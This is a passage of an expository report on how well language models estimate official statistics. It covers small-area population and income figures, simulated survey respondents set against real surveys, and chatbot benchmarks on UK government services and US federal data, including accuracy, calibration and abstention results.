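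A model could also answer with a range. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models, now superseded, for a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics. Most concerned narrow groups, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models' estimates were about as good as those someone with no prior knowledge could make by measuring five randomly chosen members of each group.

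OpenAI's o4-mini estimated health statistics more accurately than a random sample of five people 74% of the time, but more accurately than a sample of 30 only 38% of the time. Combining its estimates with the five-person sample was more accurate than using the sample alone in 70% of cases. With 30 people, the combination was better only half the time, so a health agency with 30 respondents would have gained nothing from asking the model. For company finances, adding the model's estimates still improved accuracy with a sample of 30.

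The stated uncertainty was only sometimes useful. Wider distributions generally went with larger errors for health statistics, but not reliably for salaries or company finances. An agency would have to check a model's ranges on the agency's own subject before showing them to residents.

### Making the answers add up

An agency can adjust a model's answers afterward so that they agree, which statisticians call reconciliation. One method averages the model's tract total with the sum of its block group figures, then scales the block groups to match that average. For Grok's answers about the Chicago Lawn tract, the average of 5,821 and 4,446 is about 5,134, so each block group's figure rises by about 15%. This makes the tract total less accurate, changing it from 3% too high to 9% too low. Across the 30 tracts, however, the method lowered the median tract error in all nine settings, by 2.9 to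 6.2 percentage points, though the improvement was statistically clear in only three.

An even simpler method is to discard the model's estimate for the tract and add up its estimates for the block groups. On tracts that Shah and colleagues had held back in the second study, this cut GPT-6.1 Sol's typical population error from about 20% to about 14%. Asking about the tract 12 times and averaging the answers barely helped, because averaging removes random variation but not the bias towards a typical size. Asking about the block groups adds new information. Shah and colleagues had not specified this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation elsewhere.

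The researchers also listed a tract and its block groups in one prompt. The block-group figures then nearly always added up to within 1% of the tract figure, though the prompt didn't ask for this, because the models produced a total and divided it, often by land area. In all five settings tested, dividing the model's total equally would have been at least as accurate. An auditor using this check therefore has to ask about each area separately, because a model that sees the whole list can pass without having any more information about the places on it.

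A rule that multiplies each area's land by the county's average population density also passes perfectly, but its median error for tracts was 62%, about four times that of the two main models.

Among the nine settings, those with larger coherence errors tended to have larger tract errors (a rank correlation of 0.83). The check is less useful for identifying individual bad answers. For Grok, a coherence error above 10% flagged 9 of the 10 tracts where the model was more than 20% off, but it also flagged 9 of the other 20 tracts, so half of the warnings were false alarms.

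None of these repairs works for median income, because medians cannot be summed. Shah and colleagues instead asked which ten of 29 tracts were the poorest. Each main model's list changed by one tract when it was built from answers about block groups instead of tracts. The larger problem was that each model's tract-level list included only seven of the ten poorest tracts by published income, so a county using either list to direct aid would have missed three.

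### Statistics for subgroups and wholes

A model's rates for subgroups must also agree with its rate for the whole population, which should equal the subgroup rates averaged by group size. Suppose a model estimates the disability rate at 12% for people under 65 and 40% for older people, and a fifth of the county is 65 or over. The rate for the whole county must then be 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 40, or 17.6%. If the model's direct estimate for the county is 14%, its estimates are inconsistent.

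According to Shah and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found such contradictions when they divided populations into described subgroups. When models answered as a member of each group, the combined answers for finer subgroups often matched reference data better than answers about the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy. Similarly, in the Cook County result, the sum of the parts was a better estimate than the direct answer.

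Strong models are much more consistent when they have the information they need. Potash (*Latent Coherence*, 2026) gave seven models short records, such as a fault-inspection log for a pump, and asked for the probability of an event both directly and through its possible causes. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but these results suggest that the inconsistent estimates for Cook County come more from missing knowledge than from an inability to relate parts to wholes.

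In all seven models, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors. When the answers conflicted, the direct one was usually less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the one built from parts was usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency therefore can't rely on adding up the parts to improve every model's estimates.

Language models have been poor at estimating how characteristics vary across the US population. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) used ten national datasets to set 169 tasks, such as giving the share of people with diabetes by age, race and income. A score of 100 means that a model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means that they are no better than a crude rule, such as answering 50% for every group. The best average among the main set of models was 22 on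 tasks with one characteristic and 17 on tasks with two to five.

The method made those scores lower than they should have been. It used questions such as whether a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana, and treated the model's probability of answering "yes" as its estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who had. A model that always picks the more likely answer does badly on this test even if it has learned the share. When Plečko and colleagues asked for a probability directly, the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 on the harder tasks rose from 17 to 33.

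Giving the correct overall national rate for every subgroup would have scored 46. No model reached that score, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were tested on only a subset of the tasks. Because that method starts from the correct national rate, the result doesn't show whether the models were wrong about the overall level or about the differences between groups. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

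Like an overall calibration error, the score can hide large errors about small groups, because it weights each group's error by the group's share of the population.

### Places with less written about them

Cook County is probably an easy case, since Chicago is one of the most written-about cities in the world. Even within large cities, errors vary with how well documented a neighbourhood is. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, including Chicago. About 31% of the recommendations matched no real restaurant in the area. These were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and fewer graduates. With those factors held constant, they were also more common where incomes were higher, so poverty alone does not explain the pattern.

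Web search significantly reduced the number of invented restaurants in only two of the five cities, while giving the models a list of real restaurants almost eliminated the inventions. For population figures, the equivalent of that list is the census table, which an assistant can look up, but there is no equivalent for a structural gap.

Other tests show similar differences between countries. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), models did worse on questions about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than on questions about New York. Cairo is one of the largest cities in Africa, so population size does not explain this gap. It also did not explain the gap for India and China. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) reports gaps of up to 50% between regions such as Africa and North America when models reconstructed travel routes.

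Local data can make up for some of what a language model lacks. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) tested predictions of how people in different neighbourhoods move around. In Atlanta, statistical models trained on local data were about 15 percentage points more accurate than the best language model.

### Errors that still add up

The adding-up check can't detect an error that affects the parts and the whole in the same proportion. Suppose a tract on a reservation has 1,000 residents, 400 in one block group and 600 in the other. If the census misses a tenth of the people in each, it counts 360 and 540, which still add up to its tract total of 900.

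| Model's answers (two block groups, then the tract) | Do they add up? | Do they match the census? | Are they true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 300 and 900 | No | Only for the tract | No |
| 200, 300 and 500 | Yes | No | No |
| 360, 540 and 900 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 400, 600 and 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |

The check identifies only the first set of answers as wrong. Comparing the answers with census counts also identifies the second set. But this comparison gives the third set a perfect score because it matches the census, even though it leaves out 100 people, and it marks the correct answers as 11% too high.

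This hardly affects the conclusions about Cook County, because the models' typical errors were several times larger than the estimated national undercounts of Black and Hispanic people in 2020. But as models' estimates get closer to the census counts, errors in the census will account for a growing share of the remaining difference. Comparing the estimates with the published counts can't show how large that share is, and the Census Bureau's follow-up survey has no results for individual tracts.

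## Simulated survey respondents compared with real surveys

To simulate a survey respondent, a user describes a person to a language model, such as a 34-year-old woman who lives on a reservation and left school at 18, and asks it to answer survey questions as she would. The model can produce 10,000 answers for a small community in an afternoon, while a statewide survey may interview three people from that community, or none. Agencies short of respondents have reason to try simulated ones, which cost little and can stand in for people no interviewer has reached.

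Survey organisations are already trying simulated respondents. In 2026, the Pew Research Center gave a language model its panel members' profiles and earlier answers and asked it to complete new questionnaires for them. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by about 12 points on average, according to *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes several companies that now sell similar simulated panels.

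### More answers, same bias

Suppose 45% of a community's adults have put off medical care because of the cost, but a model answering as them gives "yes" 50% of the time. Hou and Wang split the expected squared error of the simulated percentage into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of one answer / number of answers + bias²

The variance of one answer is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the bias is 0.05. Generating more answers shrinks only the first part.

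| Simulated answers | Stated margin of error | Typical actual error | How often the 95% interval contains 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 5.2 points | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 5.0 points | Almost never |

With 10,000 simulated answers, the stated margin of error is 1 point, but the actual error is 5 points. A very large survey with uneven response has the same false precision.

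False precision also causes problems when an agency combines simulated and real answers. Statisticians often weight two estimates by the inverse of their variances. Suppose a real sample has a standard error of 5 points, and a simulated one has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10. Hou and Wang calculate that weighting by variance alone gives the simulated estimate 96% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 9.7 points, almost twice the real sample's. If the agency knew the size of the bias but not its direction, the best weight for the simulated estimate would be 20%, and the typical error would be 4.5 points.

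Adjusting the mix of simulated people doesn't remove the bias either. In another of the review's examples, two groups each make up half of a population, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second would answer yes, so the true figure is 50%. The simulated panel draws 70% of its members from the first group and 30% from the second, and they answer yes too often, at rates of 40% and 80%. Its overall figure is 52%, close to the true one. Correcting the mix to half and half raises the figure to 60%, because having too many members from the first group, which answers yes less often, had offset most of the error in the answers.

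### Ten methods on one Korean survey

An agency with few respondents has options other than simulation, including small-area estimation. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared simulated respondents with these alternatives on the same data. Kim preregistered the methods and decision rule, although a pilot with 100 respondents had informed the predictions.

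The data came from 8,675 people in 4,016 households in the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey. Kim divided them into 14 groups by sex and age band and treated the full survey's percentages as the truth. The main comparison used six yes-or-no questions about media use, such as whether people used YouTube or messaging apps. Kim then drew 200 samples at each of five sizes (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people) and measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth. In a second test, Kim removed one group at a time from the sample, as if no survey had reached it.

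The simulated panel had about 8,000 respondents from each of two models, Google's Gemini and LG's EXAONE. The models answered as invented Koreans from a public collection of personas.

Four of the ten methods used only the new sample, without shrinkage: direct estimation, weighting to known population totals, a simple regression on age and sex, and a crude rule that gave every group the overall average. Two used shrinkage. Partial pooling took account of age and sex, while the other method only pulled each group towards the overall average. Two methods used the previous year's survey, either unchanged or updated with the new sample. The last two used the simulated panel. The table gives average errors in percentage points for the main methods and for an eleventh that Kim added later.

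| Method | Surveyed groups, 100 people | Surveyed groups, 800 people | Missing group, 50 people | Missing group, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation | 10.9 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Partial pooling | 6.5 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Simulated panel as a prior (EXAONE) | 7.8 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Simulated panel, corrected for bias (EXAONE) | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Previous year's survey, unchanged | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
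| Overall average for every group | 12.2 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Partial pooling with the simulated panel as a covariate (Gemini, added later) | 5.5 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.7 |

Partial pooling with 100 respondents was about as accurate as direct estimation with 384. Kim had predicted that direct estimation would match partial pooling at between 200 and 400 respondents, but it was still less accurate at 800.

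The previous year's survey gave the most accurate estimates when the new sample was small, but it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim cut it to the same size as the new sample, partial pooling on the new sample was more accurate at every size. An agency that already has a large, recent survey of a group should still start with that survey.

How useful the simulated panel was depended on how Kim used it. As a prior, the panel's figure for a group is a starting point that real answers then update. If the panel's figure is p, the prior counts as much as κ respondents, and y of the group's n real respondents answer yes, then:

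estimate = (y + κp) / (n + κ)

Suppose p is 40%, κ is 20, and 9 of 30 real respondents answer yes. The estimate is (9 + 8) / 50, or 34%. For a group missing from the survey, y and n are both zero, so the formula returns the panel's 40% no matter how many people the survey reached in other groups. The error for missing groups therefore stayed at 14.4 points at every sample size, which was worse than assigning every group the overall average.

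The bias correction did better. It estimated how the panel's error changed with age among the surveyed groups, then subtracted the predicted error from every group's figure. With 50 respondents and a missing group, the corrected panel was more accurate than partial pooling in 92.5% of the draws, short of the 97.5% required by Kim's rule. With 400 or more respondents, partial pooling was clearly more accurate. When Kim improved the partial pooling model's treatment of age and sex, its error with 50 respondents fell to 9.9 points, close to the corrected panel's 9.5.

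Correction also adds noise, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the bias. When Kim corrected the previous year's survey in the same way with 100 respondents, its error for missing groups rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points.

After the registered comparison, Kim tried adding the panel's figures to the partial pooling model as a predictor alongside age and sex. The model estimates from the surveyed groups how much weight to give this predictor. If a panel overstates media use everywhere but ranks the groups correctly, the model can use the ranking without adopting the wrong level. This is probably why Gemini's answers reduced the error for missing groups at every sample size, even though its raw figures were off by 13.7 points. EXAONE's answers reduced the error by less than a point. For groups already in the sample, the improvement was clear only with Gemini and 50 respondents. Kim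 devised this method after seeing the other results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

The survey's youngest band covered ages 10 to 19, but the persona collection contained nobody under 19, so every simulated teenager was 19. No correction could solve this problem. The simulated panel's figures for teenagers differed from those of real 19-year-olds by 7.5 points and from those of the whole band by 11.8. Only 75 real respondents were 19, so these gaps are rough. An agency can check for this kind of mismatch before generating any answers.

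No method produced 95% intervals that contained the true figure 95% of the time. When the sample included every group, interval coverage for partial pooling was 86% with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. Coverage fell because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the model's own bias. With Gemini's panel as a prior, coverage was only 53–56% for groups missing from the sample. Adding the panel as a covariate improved the estimates but did not fix the intervals.

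Kim's groups were also easier cases than most undercounted populations. They were small samples from large populations, and when one group was missing, the sample still included people of the same age and the other sex. A survey that misses a tribal community may have no such close match.

### Flattened and exaggerated differences

A simulated panel can get the overall figure exactly right and still misrepresent a minority's views. If 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large group support a policy, a panel that gives 50% for both groups matches the overall figure but misses the 40-point difference between them.

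Wang and colleagues tested for this with real answers from 1,000 members of Pew's panel and 1,513 American respondents to an international survey on national identity. They gave each model eight of a person's earlier answers and a profile with 15 facts, then asked it to answer other questions as that person. They focused on pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points.

In both surveys, the typical simulated difference between groups was about a fifth of the real one. For example, the share of real respondents who thought the federal government should not prioritise reducing inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among white ones, but seven of the 11 main models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. A statistical model that had learned from other people's answers to the same questions preserved 74% of the typical difference in the Pew survey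 and 55% in the other.

The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, much better than differences in attitudes. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes. The models did worst on differences by religion and ethnic origin. In the real survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven models' simulated responses, atheists were more likely to say so. For ethnic origin, the typical simulated difference was close to zero, and almost half of the clear differences were in the wrong direction.

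To find out where the simulated differences came from, the researchers paired each person's earlier answers with somebody else's profile. The median model reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew survey when they grouped the results by the profile in the prompt, but 12% when they grouped them by people's actual characteristics. The models therefore relied more on the demographic label than on what the person had said.

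Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups. The researchers gave four models only a demographic profile and compared their answers with those in a US survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers.

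The two studies contradict each other partly because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted a reversed difference as negative, which lowers the typical ratio. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between whichever groups came out highest and lowest, so a reversed difference could still count as a large gap. They also included questions on which real groups barely differ.

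The results also depend on the form of the answers. The gaps reported for Sonnet come from prompts that asked for a single answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for one group and 45% for another. If it always returns the more likely answer, the 10-point difference becomes 100 points. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the probabilities of all the options.

Chance probably adds to the exaggeration too, because the simulated gaps come from only about 100 people per question, while the real ones come from thousands. If 100 people were split evenly into seven political groups and answered yes or no at random, the highest and lowest groups would differ by about 36 points on average. But politics would explain only about 6% of the variation in those random answers, so chance cannot account for the result on banks.

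Both sets of results are consistent with models answering from the group label. Models can exaggerate differences when a label carries strong stereotypes, as political labels do, and understate or reverse them when the label carries little or misleading information. An agency cannot know in advance which error to expect for a little-documented community, so it cannot correct the answers with a standard multiplier.

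Simulated members of one group can also be too much alike. Hou and Wang cite another team, Wang and colleagues (2025), who compared models' open-ended replies with those of real group members and found that assigning a model an identity can reduce the diversity of its answers. A simulated panel could therefore miss disagreements within a community even if its average answer were right.

### How many people a model is worth

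Huang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, developed a way to choose how many simulated answers to use. The method needs a set of questions that real people have already answered:

1. Have the model simulate many answers to each question.
2. Take the first few answers to each question, calculate a 95% interval from them, and check whether it contains the real average.
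3. Repeat with more answers. The intervals narrow around the model's own averages, so more of them miss the real ones.
4. Choose the largest number of answers up to which the share of misses never exceeds 2.5%.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the real averages also come from samples. When an interval misses the true average, sampling error is about equally likely to push the observed average towards the interval or away from it. The check is certain to detect a miss only when the observed average moves away, so it may detect as few as half of the misses.

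The researchers double the variance to allow for bias, which widens the intervals, and then halve the chosen number to get the human equivalent. They compare the model to a call centre that sends each query at random to one of a hidden staff of real people, so someone who rings 10,000 times still hears only from the same staff.

On 385 opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of eight models, all now superseded, and its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 real people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated pupils, each model's answers were about as informative as answers from 20 real people or fewer.

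The method also guarantees that, for a new question drawn from the same pool, the interval contains the true average with probability at least about 95% minus √(2/m), where m is the number of questions used to choose the sample size. Huang and colleagues used 60% of the opinion questions for this, or 231, so the guaranteed minimum is about 86%. In their tests, the intervals did better, with miss rates close to or below the target.

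But this guarantee holds only on average across questions. Hou and Wang point out that if intervals contain the truth for 99% of the questions in one category and 59% in another, and the second category makes up a tenth of the pool, the average is still 95%. That second category could be questions about small groups.

The figure of 58 also applies to estimates for the US population. To calculate a similar figure for a small community, an agency would need many questions that enough community members had already answered. Each opinion question in the experiment had at least 400 real responses, and a community of 400 could reach that minimum only if every member answered.

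### Training models on survey answers

The models in these comparisons were not specially trained to predict survey answers, and such training helps considerably. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with the distribution of answers from different subpopulations. They trained four open models on the 3,229 questions that came from Pew's panel. Each training example named a group, such as people living in the American South, and the training penalised the model for giving too little probability to answers that many people in that group chose.

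They then tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on a survey by a different organisation. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. Training reduced this distance by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives.

| Predictions for 22 US groups | Other Pew questions | Different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
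| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed about 40–50% of the gap between the best prompt and the fresh human sample. Suh and colleagues also report that the improvement was consistent across groups of different sizes and carried over to groups absent from the training data. This is the best evidence that a model can learn something about a group from surveys of other groups.

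A test on an "unseen" group still needs real answers from that group to check the predictions. Success with groups that a national panel reaches does not show that the method works for groups the panel misses.

Detailed information about individuals can also make simulated answers more accurate. Hou and Wang describe a study by Park and colleagues (2026) in which a model predicted 60.4% of people's survey answers correctly from demographics and 72.8% when it also had interviews and other survey answers. When the same people retook the survey, 79.5% of their answers matched their earlier ones. But this approach requires a long interview with each person, so it cannot supply answers for people nobody has interviewed.

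### When simulated answers may inform an estimate

The safest approach starts with a random sample of the group. The agency has a model predict the answer of everyone in the group, averages the predictions, and adds the average error (real answer minus predicted answer) among the people surveyed. This estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the sample is random, everyone selected responds, and the agency did not use the same answers to tune the model. Better predictions make the estimate more precise.

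The gain in precision may be small. In a dietary survey that Hou and Wang discuss, the tuned version of this method improved precision about as much as adding 14% more respondents would, while using the predictions at full weight made the estimate less precise. For a community with 30 respondents, that would be about four extra people.

If the sample contains few or no members of the group, the agency has to rely on other groups. The evidence supports using simulated answers in a published estimate only under these conditions:

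- **Real answers set the weight.** The agency uses the simulated answers as a covariate or corrects them with real data, and never counts them as extra respondents.
- **The simulated people match the group.** The persona source includes the group and covers the same ages, places and other defining characteristics.
- **The simulated answers improve the estimate.** The agency removes comparable groups from its data and checks that the estimates for them are more accurate than those from the same model without simulated answers, and than the last real survey. It does this at the sample size it can afford.
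- **The intervals work for similar groups.** They contain the true figure about as often as stated, and generating more answers does not by itself make them narrower.
- **Comparisons pass their own test.** If the agency publishes differences between groups, it checks the size and direction of those differences separately from the overall figures.

These conditions are a proposal based on several studies, and nobody has tested them together on a small minority. Kim recommends, as a minimum standard, testing on missing groups and at several sample sizes. Hou and Wang compared 27 studies, only two of which examined how often intervals contain the true figure. The review found no adequate evidence of this kind for small groups.

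Privacy limits what an agency can put in the prompt. In the Pew sample used by Wang and colleagues, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, and adding eight survey answers raised that to 90%. Using people's real profiles did little to improve overall population estimates, so an agency can often leave those profiles out.

For a group that no survey has reached, the agency can run these checks only on other groups, and the results may not apply to the unsurveyed group. The agency can still use simulated answers to test a draft questionnaire or decide which groups to oversample, as Suh and colleagues suggest, because real interviews will follow.

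## Tests of chatbots on public services and official statistics

People ask chatbots whether they qualify for a benefit, how to vote and how common diabetes is in their county. Since 2025, several organisations have tested models on such questions. Most of these tests were not designed around small populations, and the most detailed ones used only questions that have an answer. The results therefore show more about whether models can find information than whether they can detect that none exists.

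### British government services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about benefits, taxes, immigration and other public services in the UK. A language model generated 22,066 questions with answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's main website. It wrote each question in the informal style of online forums, from the viewpoint of an invented person with a given age, education, profession, income, level of digital skill and home nation. Seven of the tested models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered a sample of 500.

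To score a reply, a small model split it into separate claims and checked each claim against the expected answer:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims / facts in the expected answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts, and a model makes 16 claims, of which six are supported. Precision is 0.375, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.5.

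The table gives results for five of the models. In a second run, the prompt also included three examples of questions and good answers.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstention | Abstention with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 1.52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 0.82% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 0.00% |
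| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 1.52% |

ChatGPT 5.2's typical answer was good, but its weaker answers were much worse. Half scored 0.956 or more, and the mean was 0.810, so the other half must have averaged 0.66 or less.

A reply can also score high despite a serious mistake. If the expected answer has 10 facts and a reply makes 12 claims, 11 of them supported, the reply scores 0.96, about the same as ChatGPT 5.2's median. But if the unsupported claim is that the person can get a grant that does not exist where they live, they may waste weeks trying to apply.

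The scores may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku's replies contained an average of 16.6 more claims than the expected answers. Because recall cannot exceed 1, its mean score of 0.873 implies an average precision of at least 0.77, so the judge, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, probably accepted many of the extra claims as supported. Either the replies repeated claims or the judge was lenient.

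### Why a low abstention rate is hard to interpret

Across the 11 models and both runs, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 1.6%. The program that detected abstentions misclassified about one in 150 valid answers as an abstention, so most of these rates are indistinguishable from zero.

Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a model that knew all the guidance would have had no reason to abstain. The low abstention rates are a problem because the models gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Majithia and colleagues conclude that models hardly ever say "I don't know". This fairly describes how the models handled gaps in their own knowledge, but the test cannot show what they do when the information does not exist anywhere.

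A reply counts as an abstention if it corrects a mistaken assumption without otherwise answering, but not if it answers and recommends checking with an expert. If someone in Scotland asks how to claim a grant available only elsewhere in the UK, the most useful reply is "you can't get that grant in Scotland", but the program might classify it as a failure to answer.

### Less common circumstances

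The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that led the research, published some of the wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, which answered every question, wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly told someone caring for a child whose parents had died that they could get Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died.

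Qwen3-32B also told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for personal tax returns. The right return and deadline depend on the charity's legal form, which the question had not mentioned, so the model should have asked for it. An assistant that can only answer or abstain would handle this case badly, because the guidance exists but applying it requires one more fact.

These examples suggest that models apply the usual rule to people it does not fit, much as they assign typical populations to unusual neighbourhoods. The examples do not show how often this happens. Results could be compared by the invented people's home nation, age and education level, but Majithia and colleagues report only overall results for each model. Their categories also leave out ethnicity, disability and first language.

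Newer models are better at working out what a household pays or receives. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) compares models' estimates of US taxes and benefits for 100 households with results from PolicyEngine's own software. At the end of September, GPT-6 Sol had the highest exact-match score of the 46 models, at 95.0%, and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 92.1%. But 100 households are too few to reveal problems in small groups, because a random sample of that size would include, on average, half a household from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

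### Explaining a statistic and finding its value

The Urban Institute, a US think tank, reported in May 2026 that language models often gave low-quality responses to questions about education and workforce data. In an October follow-up, *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data* (Gutierrez et al., 2026), experts evaluated changes intended to make the data easier for models to use.

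Errors are hard to spot because wrong answers can look plausible. In a simple experiment described by the UK's Market Research Society, most chatbots failed to answer a question about a British statistic. Every answer was within the expected range and sounded authoritative, but few were right, and no chatbot was right repeatedly.

A pilot at the US General Services Administration found that models were much better at explaining official statistics than at giving the right numbers. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in July 2025, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked about data from USAspending, which tracks federal government awards, and CDC PLACES, the federal collection of small-area estimates that includes the local disability figures discussed earlier. They asked each model every question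 ten times.

On questions about how the CDC produces and defines its estimates, ChatGPT was right 93% of the time and Gemini 88%. When the researchers asked for actual figures, overall accuracy was 2.1% for PLACES and 0% for USAspending. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of the trials that asked for a PLACES figure, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

Many of ChatGPT's mistakes came from looking in the wrong year's release. Most PLACES figures come out two years after the survey behind them, so those for 2022 are in the 2024 release. When asked for a 2022 figure, the models typically looked in the 2022 release.

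Mendoza and colleagues warn that good explanations can make bad numbers more convincing. Someone who follows a chatbot's link to the official PLACES site may reasonably assume the number came from there, but in many cases the chatbot had falsely attributed it to PLACES.

### Connecting the model to the data

The researchers then tried more detailed prompts, but naming the dataset, asking for sources and linking to technical documentation did not make ChatGPT reliable. When they pasted the relevant database record into the prompt, ChatGPT gave the right figure almost every time, so its main weakness was in finding the record.

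To fix this, they connected the models to official data using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models use outside software. For a question about asthma in a county, the model reads a description of the available tools, chooses one, and fills in the year, health measure and type of area. The tool queries the official database and returns the record, which the model uses to write its answer.

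An August 2025 test of the connections used Claude Sonnet 4. Without a connection, the model did not attempt any of ten new questions about PLACES and instead explained how to look up the data. With a connection, it answered all ten correctly in every trial. On 19 questions about USAspending that the connection was built to handle, it was right 89.5% of the time. The two results average about 95%.

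Claude's accuracy without the connection was 18% across both datasets. This is a fairer baseline for the 95% than the 2.1% from the first test, which used different models and questions. Accuracy therefore rose by 77 percentage points, to 95%, but *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the report's release in May, describes the improvement as "by 95%".

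The PLACES result is strong evidence that a connection can solve a retrieval problem, but it comes from only ten questions. If these were a random sample of what people ask, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Repeating each question shows how stable the answers are but doesn't increase the number of different questions tested.

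When a question requires calculation, a model has to find the right data and then calculate correctly. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) found that models made large errors when they analysed complex statistical data by reasoning alone, and were much more accurate when they could write and run code.

### Whether the uncertainty came through

The CDC publishes 95% confidence intervals with its PLACES estimates. The pilot's first two rounds included a question about the interval for the share of adults who smoke in Kings County, New York. The right answer was 10.5% to 13.0%.

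Another first-round question was whether diabetes was more common in Brooks County or Cameron County. Cameron County's estimate was slightly higher, but according to the answer key, the intervals were too wide for the difference to be meaningful. To answer correctly, a model had to look up both estimates and report their uncertainty.

None of the ten questions used to test the connection to PLACES asked for an interval. One asked whether physical or mental distress was more common among adults in a particular ZIP code area. The answer key gave physical distress, at 12.2% versus 12.0%, and did not mention uncertainty.

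That difference of 0.2 points might mean little. If both intervals were as wide as the one for smoking in Kings County, 2.5 points, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.64 points. If their errors were also independent, the difference would have a standard error of √2 × 0.64, or about 0.9 points. The observed difference would be less than a quarter of that, and the chance that physical distress was really more common would be only about 59%.

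The pilot's results therefore do not show whether the connection passed on the uncertainty, or whether Claude would have told users that the figures were modelled. Claude could have omitted the interval from every answer and still scored 100%. One question asked for the rate of mobility disability in ZIP code 04401, and the expected answer was simply 12.5%, which a resident might mistake for the result of a local survey.

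Reporting the interval would help, but an unusual community's true rate can lie outside it, as with any small-area estimate. The pilot could not detect such cases because it checked answers only against PLACES.

### When the connection has no answer

The connection also made the models more willing to answer when they should not have. In preliminary trials without it, ChatGPT declined 22% of requests for figures and Gemini declined 80%. With it, Claude declined in 3.4% of trials across both datasets. Because these were different models, the connection may not explain the whole difference, but three questions about USAspending give more direct evidence of the connection's effect.

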